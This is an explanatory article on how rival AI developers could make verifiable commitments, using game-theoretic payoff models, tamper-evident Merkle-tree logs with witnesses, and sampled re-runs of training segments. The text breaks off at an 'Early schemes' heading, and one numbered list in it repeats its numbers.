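# Verifiable commitments between rival AI developers: how they work and when they hold

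## Why rival developers cannot rely on promises alone

A verifiable commitment between AI developers is a promise to limit development or follow certain safety rules. The other developers can check whether the promise is kept, and the developer that made it loses something if it breaks it. "Developers" here means the companies and state programmes that train the most capable AI models, and a developer that joins an agreement is a party to it. In a multipolar arrangement, several developers have comparable strength and none can dictate to the rest, so a limit on all of them requires their agreement. Work on such agreements draws on game theory, cryptography and the history of arms control.

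Each developer may prefer that all of them hold back rather than all race, but still gain by racing while the others hold back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes this as a collective action problem between companies, in which competition leads each to invest less in safety than it otherwise would. The companies' own staff were making the same point by the summer of 2026, when more than 1,200 of them had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

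Formal models of the problem go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, rival teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. The model shows that competition pushes teams to skimp on safety, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely.

### The payoffs in a single round

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives example payoffs for two rivals who can each restrain their AI programme or race. Each cell lists the payoff to the developer choosing the row, then its rival's payoff. Higher numbers are better.

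| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Developer races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

All four figures come from the same ingredients. Survival is worth 1 to each side, and strategic control is worth a further 4, which the two split evenly if both restrain or both race. Catastrophe wipes out both values, with a probability of 10 percent if nobody races, 20 percent if one side does and 40 percent if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and restraint 0.2. So:

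- racing alone pays 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- joint restraint pays 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- a joint race pays 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- restraint while the other races pays 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan concedes that there is no evidence to guide the numerical values assigned to survival and control. The argument depends on how the four outcomes are ranked, and the numbers illustrate it.

Racing is the dominant choice for each developer, meaning that it yields more than restraint whatever the rival does. If the rival restrains, racing yields 3.2 and restraint 2.5, a difference of 0.7. If the rival races, racing yields 1.0 and restraint 0.6, a difference of 0.4. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and each ends with 1.0, although joint restraint would have given each 2.5.

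More trust between the developers does not help. A developer that assigns probability *q* to its rival holding back expects to gain 0.7*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.3*q* by racing. This gain is positive for every *q* and grows as the developer becomes more confident that its rival will hold back. The calculation assumes a single round, so neither developer can respond to a betrayal later.

### When only trust is missing

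The dilemma disappears if a single racing developer is as dangerous as two, so that catastrophe has a probability of 40 percent in either case. The same formulas then give 2.2 for racing alone and 0.4 for restraint while the other races, and the other two figures do not change. Racing alone is now worth less than joint restraint, so restraint is the best reply to restraint. Racing is still the best reply to racing (1.0 against 0.4). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag together but each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. With these numbers, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk of catastrophe from a lone racer passes 34 percent.

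In an assurance game, trust does matter. With the figures just given, a developer should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. But a developer that intends to race gets 2.2 if its rival restrains itself and only 1.0 if its rival races, so it too has reason to announce restraint. The announcement therefore carries little information. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found it far-fetched that two states would fail at a stag hunt, since they could simply talk, but that seems too quick given this incentive to mislead. Some check on conduct is worth having even in this game.

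Whether real developers face a dilemma or an assurance game depends on what they believe about the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, reduces the question to one inequality. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or a faster one that gives up some risk mitigation. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks) receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with a probability *x* below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

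If its rival stays at the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from the better odds but loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds *c*, and in a coordination game with the structure of the stag hunt if the gain is less than *c*. If its rival accelerates, a country loses *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so holding back only lowers its chance of coming first.

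Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, which makes the gain from accelerating alone equal to 2. The two games then look like this:

| | Shared cost *c* = 1 | Shared cost *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating alone | 7 | 5 |
| Joint baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Joint acceleration | 5 | 3 |
| Baseline while the other accelerates | 3 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the estimate of the danger. In the RAND model, both governments have the same estimate, which is an optimistic assumption. If one government puts *c* at 3 and the other puts it at 1, the second will accelerate, and the first should then accelerate too, however alarmed it is. Both governments must be worried, and each must know that the other is. Abraham and colleagues therefore argue that cooperation needs common knowledge of the risks as well as means of verification.

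Their model also assumes that a lone restrainer cannot reduce the danger, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops it. In its model of a race between states to superintelligence (AI far beyond human performance in nearly every economically relevant domain), the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A state that pauses and still wins avoids catastrophe, while a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing one. Suppose the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little technical uncertainty. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game. Above that, each does better to pause whatever the other does. A government that considers human extinction a real possibility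 could plausibly reach the upper figure, but one that imagines a severe but recoverable accident would not. If the rivals are unequal, the front-runner may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

When the risk of disaster is low enough, rival developers face no dilemma because both prefer to race. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each, so without a risk of disaster both do better if they race. They do better by both playing safe only once the accumulated risk from unsafe play exceeds about 13 percent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern for two firms that can change speed at any moment. When disaster is unlikely, racing is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains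 by departing alone). At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the AI race. It gives the usual payoffs as 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraint while the other races, then cuts the joint race from 2 to 1 to reflect its catastrophic risks. That change alone leaves racing dominant, since 4 still beats 3 and 1 still beats 0. The paper's more important argument is that winning may be worth less than assumed, because a leader may need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and the rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. If these problems bring the payoff for racing alone below 3, the dilemma becomes an assurance game.

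The same developers may also face different games on different issues. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

### The commitment problem

If the two developers in Gan's table meet and each promises restraint, their promises do not change the payoffs. When it is time to train the next model, each still compares 3.2 with 2.5.

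In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observed that an agreement requires a binding promise whenever either side has an incentive to cheat, and that such promises can be hard to make. One of his examples is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would promise never to inform on him but would have no reason to keep quiet once free, so both men want a way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him. Companies can make binding promises more easily because the law lets others sue them. They benefit from being open to lawsuits, since nobody would otherwise lend to them or sign a contract with them.

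Rival states have no court above them to enforce their agreements. Fearon uses the term "commitment problems" for situations in which two sides cannot reach a bargain they both prefer because at least one of them would have an incentive to renege. His example is two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

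The two gunslingers understand each other's motives perfectly, and their distrust comes from the situation they are in. AI developers may likewise still distrust each other after getting better acquainted or sincerely stating shared values. The loser of a gunfight also dies, so he cannot punish the betrayal later. How closely AI rivalry resembles a gunfight depends on whether a secret advance could put the other side permanently out of contention, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt.

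Fearon's account of preventive war adds that a rising state may offer generous terms today but cannot bind itself to keep offering them once it is more powerful. Its declining rival will therefore fight now if the expected loss of power is large compared with the harm of war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence. A developer about to gain a decisive lead can promise to share the benefits, but nobody will be able to enforce the promise afterwards. Fearon notes that the rising state can address this problem by handing over or limiting the sources of its new strength before it gains the advantage. A developer could do this, for example, by accepting limits on its computing hardware.

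### What a working mechanism needs

To make a promise hold, a mechanism has to change the payoffs a developer faces when it is tempted to break the promise. In Gan's table, a party that expected an added penalty of more than 0.7 for racing alone would hold back as long as the other party did. For a party to expect that penalty, four things have to be in place: a record of what each party did, a check that the record is true and complete, a consequence for defection (breaking the agreed limit, openly or in secret), and enough time to apply the consequence.

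A record is necessary because much of what people want to promise cannot be seen. Schelling notes that bargains often have to refer to something observable instead of what the parties care about, as when a firm pays a salesman on his sales because it cannot measure his effort. A pledge to develop AI responsibly is also a pledge of effort, but outsiders can count and compare computing hours, training data and the saved states of a model.

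A check on a developer's training records has to catch both false records, which misdescribe a training run that took place, and incomplete records, which leave a run out. Evidence that the recorded runs are described accurately may not show whether any runs are missing.

A consequence for cheating deters only if the wronged party would really impose it. In Gan's example, the wronged party responds by resuming racing, which raises its own payoff from 0.6 to 1.0 and lowers the cheater's from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat is believable because the wronged party does better by carrying it out.

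If cheating is discovered only after the cheater has won, the payoffs stay at 3.2 and 0.6. Gan takes this point from nuclear arms control. A 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures in time. Fudenberg and Koh find the same problem between firms. If a firm can keep new capabilities internal for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

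Users of any check must also trust both its kernel, the checking device itself, and its context, the surrounding facts that give the result meaning. For example, a driver might promise not to drive after drinking and fit the car with a breath-test lock, which lets the engine start only after a clean sample. The lock is the kernel, and a mechanic can test whether it measures alcohol correctly and keeps the engine off after a failed sample. But a month of clean samples shows that the driver kept the promise only if the driver, rather than a sober friend, blew into the tube, and only if the driver has no second car. Those facts are the context, and testing or improving the lock cannot establish them.

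In an agreement between AI developers, the kernel might be a program that compares a training record with the finished model. Outsiders can examine this program line by line. The context includes the claim that the developer has no other data centre. To test that claim, outsiders have to look for chips, power lines and people.

A device that blocks a forbidden training run leaves the other parties with no violation to respond to, as long as the conditions it depends on hold. A log that reveals the run afterwards is useful only if they still have time to act.

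## How a shared record is made tamper-evident

Rivals need to know if a developer rewrites its records, but the developer will not let them read its code, data or plans. A hash function lets rivals detect changes without reading the files. It is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a very common hash function, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is one sentence or a model of several terabytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an unrelated hash.

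### Hash commitments

To commit to a plan *m*, a developer picks a long random number *r*, hashes the two together and publishes the result, *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*). It keeps *m* and *r* private. Later it opens the commitment by handing both to an inspector, who hashes them again and compares the result with *c*.

The commitment binds the developer because they would need a second input with the same hash, called a collision, to open it to a different plan. The best publicly known way to find one in SHA-256 is hardly faster than trying about 2¹²⁸ inputs, far more than any computer can try.

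The commitment also hides the plan, since nobody can work backwards from *c*, but this depends on the random number. Suppose the developer hashed only a sentence stating the size of its next training run, and rivals knew that just 1,000 sizes were plausible. They could hash all 1,000 sentences and see which one matched. *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, by the cryptography engineer Valsorda, describes the same problem with a public list of hashed email addresses, which would have let anyone test guesses offline. If the developer also includes a 256-bit random number in the hash, rivals would have to guess that number too.

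### A Merkle tree from four entries

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one, the root. Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so let two-digit numbers stand in for them. To combine *x* and *y*, calculate 3*x* + 7*y* and keep the last two digits. A developer has four entries:

| Entry | Hash |
|---|---|
| Planned run | 14 |
| Chip inventory | 62 |
| Saved state of the model | 35 |
| Evaluation result | 88 |

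- 14 and 62 give 476, so the left branch is 76
- 35 and 88 give 721, so the right branch is 21
- 76 and 21 give 375, so the root is 75

An inspector who holds only the root can check the saved state. The developer hands over the saved state and two hashes, 88 and 76. The inspector hashes the saved state to get 35, combines 35 with 88 to get 21, and combines 76 with 21 to get 75, which matches the root. If the developer had altered the saved state so that its hash became 36, the same steps would end at 96.

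This toy rule is easy to cheat. Replacing 35 and 88 with 42 and 85 still gives 21, so the root stays the same. A real hash function makes such substitutions infeasible to find.

Each doubling of the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. With 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, an inspector needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, 640 bytes in all. Sending the hash of every entry would take more than 33 megabytes.

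*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) applies the method to machine learning. Its software logs when a training run used each data sample and estimates how much that sample influenced the result. It then puts the logs into a Merkle tree and publishes only the root. The root stays the same size however long training lasts, while the private log grows in proportion to the number of events. Hashing takes little computation. Most of the extra computing goes into estimating influence, which an agreement between developers could do without.

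### Logs that can only grow

A root fixes one batch of entries, but development continues for years, so the parties need an append-only log. Its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove any unnoticed. From time to time the operator publishes a tree head, which contains the current root, the number of entries and a digital signature. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. *Certificate Transparency with Enhancements and Short Proofs* (2017) describes the two proofs that such a log supports. A proof of inclusion shows that an entry is in the log, as in the calculation above. A proof of consistency shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier tree head.

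Suppose the developer adds two entries with hashes 20 and 51. Combining them gives 417, and keeping the last two digits gives 17. Combining the old root, 75, with 17 gives 344, so the new root is 44. A party that kept the old root needs only the number 17 to check that 75 leads to 44. If the operator had rewritten one of the first four entries in the meantime, the new root would not follow from 75.

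### Split views and witnesses

These proofs protect a party only against changes to the history it has already seen. In a split view, a dishonest operator keeps two histories from the start, showing one party a log with root 75 and another a log with root 96. Both logs grow properly and pass every test. *CertLedger* (2018) describes this attack on a web user. An attacker who controls a log puts a fraudulent entry into a separate version and shows that version only to the victim. The victim's proof of inclusion succeeds, and everyone else sees a log without that entry.

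A party cannot discover alone that the operator is showing different versions of the record to different parties. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains that the party has to learn which tree heads others have received, from someone other than the operator. Two tree heads signed by the operator with the same number of entries but different roots are strong evidence of misconduct that anyone can check, according to *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015).

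Witnesses can stop a split view before anyone relies on it. A witness is an independent server that remembers the last tree head it signed for each log. When the operator sends a new head, it must include a proof that the new head is consistent with the last one. The witness checks the proof and, if it is valid, signs the new head. The parties accept only heads with enough witness signatures. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) notes that this works even if an attacker has cut off the victim's other connections, because the signatures are sent with the head.

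If *k* of *N* witnesses must sign each head, two conflicting heads need 2*k* signatures in total. An honest witness signs only one of them, so at least 2*k* − *N* witnesses must cheat for both to be accepted. But *N* − *k* + 1 witnesses can halt the log by refusing to sign.

| Signatures required | Cheats needed for a split view | Refusals needed to halt the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
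| 3 of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 of 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 1 |

Valsorda settled for signatures from two of three witnesses. That is reasonable for a public directory of encryption keys but weak for a treaty, because one bribed witness would be enough to allow a split view. He also warns that requiring three of ten prevents split views only if the people inspecting the log receive signatures from at least eight of the ten, so that the two groups of witnesses overlap.

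The parties must also rely on the same witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, pointed out that if two groups of users trust entirely different witnesses, the operator can show each group a different history without anyone noticing. American and Chinese developers who each trusted only witnesses at home would face this risk, but they can prevent it by requiring signatures from both sides' witnesses.

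The number of machines is also weak evidence of independence. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 witness devices that custodians keep in different places, but one team at Google, TrustFabric, operates all of them. The 15 devices should therefore count as one witness. In an agreement among AI developers, that witness would have a stake in the outcome, because Google trains frontier models itself.

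### What Certificate Transparency has caught and missed

Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. If attackers hack or deceive the authority, it can vouch for an impostor. Google therefore proposed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. As *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) summarises it, browsers reject any certificate missing from the logs, and website owners search the logs for certificates they never requested.

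The logs were used to find unauthorised certificates in October 2026, after attackers hijacked the registries for web addresses ending in .gh, .sl and .as (Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa). CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reported that the logs contained 32 of them. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) reported that 12 were for Google and YouTube addresses. The logs did not stop the authorities from issuing the certificates, but they kept a record that the attackers could not erase.

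Engineers discovered a much cruder failure the same month. Eight certificates from the authority eMudhra, each of which could be used to vouch for any website, had private keys that anyone could guess. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reports. The keys were numbers between 4 and 237, when a proper key of that type is a number of roughly 384 bits. Anyone with copies of the certificates could have found the fault by trying a few hundred keys. One engineer called it "bonkers that no one noticed". Logging does not expose a fault unless someone tests for it, and witnesses do not help because they never judge the contents. An agreement between developers would need monitors, which are people or programs that read the entries and can recognize suspicious ones.

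Certificate Transparency also has weaker defences against split views than newer designs. Valsorda notes that browsers accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate, while newer systems require proof that it has been included. Browser makers plan to replace this arrangement with Merkle Tree Certificates, which build the log into the certificate. In *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, Ristić (2026) expects them to be in production by the end of 2027.

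The precedent of web certificates is less encouraging about whether the developers' record would be complete. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, so attackers have to log their fraudulent ones to use them. An AI developer can benefit from a secret training run without anyone else accepting the model. Cloud companies and customers could refuse unlogged models, but the developer could still use one for its own research.

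### A witnessed log or a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend together, with each block of entries containing the hash of the one before. *CertLedger* proposes one to replace the logs for web certificates. Chen and colleagues use one as a public notary for their Merkle roots. The two ways of keeping a record differ as follows:

| | Witnessed log | Public blockchain |
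|---|---|---|
| Cost | The operator stores the log, and each witness stores one tree head per log | Many computers store and process every entry, and users pay a fee for each |
| Who must be honest | Enough witnesses to rule out two conflicting heads | The holders of most of the computing power or deposited currency behind the chain |
| Who can halt it | The operator, or enough witnesses | Usually no single party, though those who assemble the blocks can delay an entry |

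Witnessing takes little hardware and little code. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* reports a test in which one witness server handled 50,000 logs, and an agreement among developers might need ten. Valsorda added a log, privacy protection and witnesses to his directory in fewer than 500 lines of code.

A public blockchain lets strangers agree on the order of payments without a bookkeeper. AI developers who sign an agreement know each other, and each can keep its own log. The operator's power to halt a log then matters less, because a developer that stops publishing halts only its own log, and the others notice immediately. Valsorda's log issues a new tree head every day, even when there are no new entries. His first version didn't check the date, so the operator could have hidden new entries by serving an old head. Checking the times on the witnesses' signatures prevents this.

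A private blockchain run by the developers would depend on the same organisations that could serve as witnesses, and in the usual designs a little over a third of them can halt it. It would add expense and little else. A public chain is more useful, as a backup. A developer could post its daily tree head there, so that even if all the witnesses conspired, they could not replace the history. The other reason to use a public chain is that it can run contracts that pay out automatically.

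### What a developer would enter

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a model entry. Its prototype trains a model on a neutral platform and produces a signed list containing hashes of the dataset and finished model, along with the settings, software environment, computing resources used and test scores. The signature deserves trust because users cannot run their own code on the platform and can only choose among approved procedures for simple classification and regression tasks. No frontier developer could work that way, and the prototype does not cover anything before or after training.

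The parties would first enter the full text of their commitments openly in the shared record, so that nobody could later dispute whether, say, a limit on computing included the fine-tuning of finished models.

A developer can also declare its chips in the shared record. It builds a Merkle tree in which each leaf gives one chip's serial number and location, then enters the root and the total number of chips. An inspector who finds a chip in a data centre asks the developer for its proof of inclusion. For an inventory of 100,000 chips, this proof takes 17 hashes and reveals nothing useful about the other chips. If the developer cannot produce the proof, the chip is undeclared.

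Before each training run, the developer commits to the run's purpose, maximum computing power, code, data, settings and random seeds, because it could write a later plan to fit whatever happened. If each item has its own leaf in the hash tree and its own random number, the developer can reveal the computing limit to inspectors while keeping the data mixture secret.

During a training run, the developer regularly enters the hash of a checkpoint, a saved state of the model, in the shared record at fixed intervals. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills two terabytes, but the entry is still 32 bytes. Inspectors can later replay the training between two checkpoints to test whether the entries are genuine.

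The developer should record each evaluation and its pass mark before running it. Otherwise it could run ten evaluations and record only the three that went well.

Sealed entries give a developer new ways to cheat. It could commit to several contradictory plans for the same run and later open whichever suits it. The rules should therefore allow only one numbered plan per run and require the developer to open every entry to inspectors eventually. The developer could also claim to have lost a file that it doesn't want to reveal, leaving only the hash. Valsorda observes that losing the original looks exactly like refusing to hand it over, so the agreement has to treat both as a breach.

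Even sealed entries reveal how many runs a rival has under way and when they started. That is a drawback if knowing more about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, as it can in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Developers can obscure this information by adding filler entries on a fixed schedule and telling only the inspectors which entries are filler.

### False entries and missing entries

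Suppose a developer owns 80,000 chips and declares 60,000. The log will preserve the false figure, with valid signatures from every witness, and will not reveal that it is false. But if inspectors later count 80,000, the developer cannot claim to have declared them all, and the other developers will have signed evidence of the lie.

If the developer trains a model on the other 20,000 chips and doesn't record the run, no proof will fail, because proofs of inclusion cover only entries that exist.

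Valsorda points out that a proof of inclusion shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest on its subject. A developer could present last year's chip inventory, with a valid proof, after logging a newer, larger one. Inspectors can catch this by reading the whole log, which is practical for the thousands of entries that a few developers would make.

### Keeping the record sound for decades

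The algorithms that protect a shared record may become insecure before a long agreement ends. Hash functions make changes to the entries detectable, and signatures establish who issued each tree head, but either can be broken while the other remains secure.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. NIST (2026) had said two days earlier that it was confident in those standards.

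Outsiders have tried to work out what broke by studying a warning that the US National Security Agency issued on 2 December. The agency told operators to look for systems using any elliptic curve except two of the larger ones, and it still allowed RSA, an older method. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads the warning in much the same way in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

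If they are right, witnessed logs are vulnerable, because their operators and witnesses commonly sign with Ed25519, which uses such a curve. Blockchains such as Bitcoin, whose signatures also use a 256-bit curve, have the same problem. Someone able to forge a log's signatures could invent an entire false history and sign it as every witness. A party that had kept its own copy of an old tree head would still notice, since the forger cannot change the hashes, but a newcomer without a copy would not. Two conflicting signed heads would also no longer prove that an operator cheated, because the operator could blame a forger for one of them.

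Nothing in the announcement points to hash functions. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards is built entirely from hash functions, so the companies' assurance indirectly covers them. But hash commitments, unlike that standard, depend on collisions being hard to find.

When only the signatures are weakening, the operator and the witnesses can easily re-stamp the record by signing the latest tree head again with a post-quantum scheme such as ML-DSA. That head fixes every earlier entry, so one new set of signatures covers the whole history. They have to do this before forgery becomes practical, while everyone still agrees on which head is genuine. IPng already lists an ML-DSA key beside the Ed25519 key for its test witnesses, but its production witness has not launched yet.

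If the hash function weakens, each developer must hash its original files again with a new function, build a new tree that pairs every old hash with its replacement, and enter the new root in the record. Only the developer holds the files behind sealed entries, so inspectors would have to check a sample of the pairs against those files. There should be time for this, because falsifying an old entry requires a second file that matches a hash already on record, which is much harder to find than any two files with the same hash.

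The parties can also prepare from the start by recording two hashes of every file, from unrelated functions such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, and by signing every head under two unrelated schemes. A forger would then have to break both. Switching to the newest scheme alone would be risky. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an AI-assisted attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, although no production system was affected. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness means being able to change algorithms. A rival developer with something to hide could stall such a change, so the agreement should state in advance who can order a re-stamping and how quickly everyone must comply.

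## Tying the record to the training that took place

A witnessed log preserves false entries as well as true ones, so inspectors need to test whether the recorded training produced the declared model. They work from a training transcript, which records a run's data, code, settings and saved states.

Matching hashes do not prove that the recorded training plan produced the recorded model. A developer could log the hash of a harmless training plan and the hash of a model that it trained in some other way, and both hashes would be correct. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, attribute this gap to the fact that nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit. Repeating the whole run would not help much because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points end in different, equally valid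 models. But inspectors can re-run short stretches of training, since a few steps that start from a recorded state and use recorded data come out almost the same every time.

### Re-running a sample

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the model processes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which each of its weights should change. A routine called the optimiser then changes the weights. A checkpoint has to include the optimiser's own running averages as well as the weights, or nobody could resume from it. The basic protocol has five stages:

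1. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, code, settings, dataset, random seeds and order of the data.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at fixed intervals, say every 100 steps, and enters the hash in the shared record.
3. Once all the hashes are in, the verifier picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints.
2. For each chosen segment, the developer hands over both checkpoints and the data used between them. The verifier checks them against the record.
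3. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, runs the 100 steps on a cluster it trusts and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The segments to be checked must be chosen after the developer makes its commitments, since a developer that knew them in advance could run only those honestly. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the choice from the developer's own hashes and a public random number that appears only after the commitments. In its protocol, the closing checkpoint of one segment is also the opening checkpoint of the next, so a developer cannot supply a convenient pair for each segment separately. The first checkpoint must match the declared starting model. The last must match the delivered model, because otherwise a flawless transcript could belong to a different model.

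### How many segments to check

Suppose a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *k* segments. Each check misses the false segments with probability 1 − *f*, so the verifier finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 1 percent false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1 percent. The table below extends one in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The figures hold if re-running a false segment always exposes it and the run has many more segments than the verifier checks.

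| Segments checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% | 25.9% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 63.2% |

If forbidden work makes up a fraction *f* of a run, the verifier needs about 3/*f* checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting it, however long the run is. But a forbidden job of 1,000 steps is 1 percent of a run of 100,000 steps and only 0.1 percent of a run of a million. If the job is one unbroken stretch, 300 checks catch it about 95 percent of the time in the shorter run and about 26 percent in the longer one.

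Sampling suits limits on the size of a run better than rules about its content. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) considers a developer that secretly trains on more data than it declared. If the developer uses twice the declared amount, half its steps involve undeclared data, and seven random checks have a 99 percent chance of exposing it. The verifier needs only two checks for the same chance if the developer uses ten times the declared amount, but 49 if it uses 10 percent more. Adding a banned skill or a hidden behaviour may take far fewer false steps, which would make it harder to catch by sampling.

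Detection can deter cheating without being certain. With Gan's payoffs, a developer gains 0.7 from undetected cheating, and timely detection reduces its payoff by 2.2. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile when the chance of detection exceeds 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. 300 checks are easily enough to deter a falsification of 1 percent but not quite enough to deter one of 0.1 percent, though such a small violation would probably gain the developer less than 0.7.

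### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A training chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip model, the software, the number of chips and sometimes on which part finishes first. Each training step builds on the last, so the differences can grow.

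The verifier has to tolerate enough mismatch for honest developers to pass, but a wider tolerance leaves more room for deliberate changes. Longer segments save storage but may need a wider tolerance.

Alternatively, the developer can force its chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested this with a seven-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training slowed by 1.6 percent with text sequences of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) and by 8.2 percent with sequences of 8,192. But the settings that fix the order cut communication speed by at least 64 percent for one common way of splitting a model among the chips in a server. Cankaya would rather have the developer log everything that affects rounding, such as the chip type, software versions and batch sizes, so that the verifier can imitate the rounding later. He has demonstrated this on a four-billion-parameter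 model answering prompts, but not on training.

Even perfectly repeatable software would leave some false alarms, because chips occasionally corrupt data without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such events in a training run of ten million chip-hours, which is about what a 405-billion-parameter model needs. A single corrupted value looks the same as a deliberate change. Cankaya warns that the agreement will collapse under false positives if the parties treat every mismatch as a violation. But if they ignore mismatches, a cheater can blame the hardware. He wants them to agree beforehand on a series of investigations, each disclosing more than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

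### Early schemes

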